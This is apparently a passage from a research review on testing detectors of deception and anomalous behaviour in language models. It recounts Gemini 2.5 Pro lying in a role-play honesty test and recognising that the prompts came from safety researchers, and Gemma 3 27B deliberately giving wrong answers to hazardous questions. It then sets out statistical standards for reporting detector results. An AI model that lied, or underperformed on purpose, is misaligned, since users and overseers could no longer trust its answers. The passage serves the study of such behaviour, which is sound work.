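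Role-play creates another ambiguity, because a model that treats a prompt as fiction may not intend to deceive anyone. In one test from MASK, a benchmark of model honesty, the model plays a secret service agent who is hiding a security breach from the president. Gemini 2.5 Pro lied as expected, but it wrote its answer like a scene from a novel, describing the agent's posture and voice. When researchers asked it what job the person who wrote such prompts probably had, it often suggested AI safety researcher, an answer it rarely gave for real users' prompts.

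A prompt can also change what a model believes. The researchers told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, and then found it very hard to get Gemini to drop the claim. But with the characters in MASK, one request to stop role-playing almost always worked. If Gemini had come to believe that it was Qwen, it wasn't lying when it said so.

The same label may describe different behavior in different models. On an early version of the single-letter hazardous questions from Liars' Bench, Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter and then told the user it had done so deliberately. The test would count this as a lie, but it is hardly an attempt to deceive. Another model might give the same letter and conceal the reason. A detector's scores on the two models would then measure performance on different tasks.

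Smith and colleagues consider several ways around the shortage and find each useful but incomplete. Labels taken from a model's written reasoning would cover only the deception that the model wrote about, and a detector that merely reacted to words about deceiving someone would score perfectly on them. Fine-tuning can make a model say false things without giving it the beliefs that would make them lies. Cases from ordinary use are more realistic, but they leave more possible explanations for the model's behavior.

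The paper recommends changing the situation slightly and checking whether the model's behaviour changes with what its audience believes. It also suggests studying agents, since an agent's actions can contradict its statements. Both approaches take much more work per example than labelling prompts by the name in them, so realistic test sets will probably be small.

### What a sound test should report

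Researchers should choose the layer, the features and the scoring rule before they see any test labels. In Text-ADBench, the nearest-neighbour detector averaged 0.907, the highest of any method, when Xiao and Fan took the best embedding for each dataset, a choice that requires labels. Averaged over all the embeddings, it scored 0.777, behind both an autoencoder and the local outlier factor.

Researchers should also report whether they refitted the detector or transferred it unchanged, whether the fitting data could have contained anomalies, and whether the detector used the test batch.

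Evaluators should report AUROC separately for each dataset, with the worst result as prominent as the average. Developers also need to know what share of anomalies the detector catches at a threshold set in advance on trusted data, and how often that threshold causes false alarms on new normal inputs. If a detector raises no false alarms on n normal inputs, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% therefore takes around 3,000 normal inputs, even if none of them causes an alarm. Evaluators should then estimate what share of alarms will be real, and state how rare they assume anomalies will be in use.

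Some of the normal test inputs should be new in harmless ways, such as unfamiliar names, topics or formats. Researchers should also run a very simple baseline on the same test, because a high score for the detector means little if text length or a single word separates normal inputs from anomalous ones. They also need to confirm that each model has learned the unusual behaviour.

Finally, the test should cover several fine-tuned copies of each model and as many distinct tasks as possible. Suppose a researcher draws tasks at random from those that matter, and the detector works on every one. After one task, the detector could still fail on up to 95% of the others, at 95% confidence. After eight tasks, that limit falls to 31%, and getting it below 5% takes 59 tasks. Leaving whole datasets out of training, as Fomin did with misuse probes, makes better use of the available tasks but does not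 add new ones. These limits are also optimistic, because existing benchmarks are not random samples of real uses.
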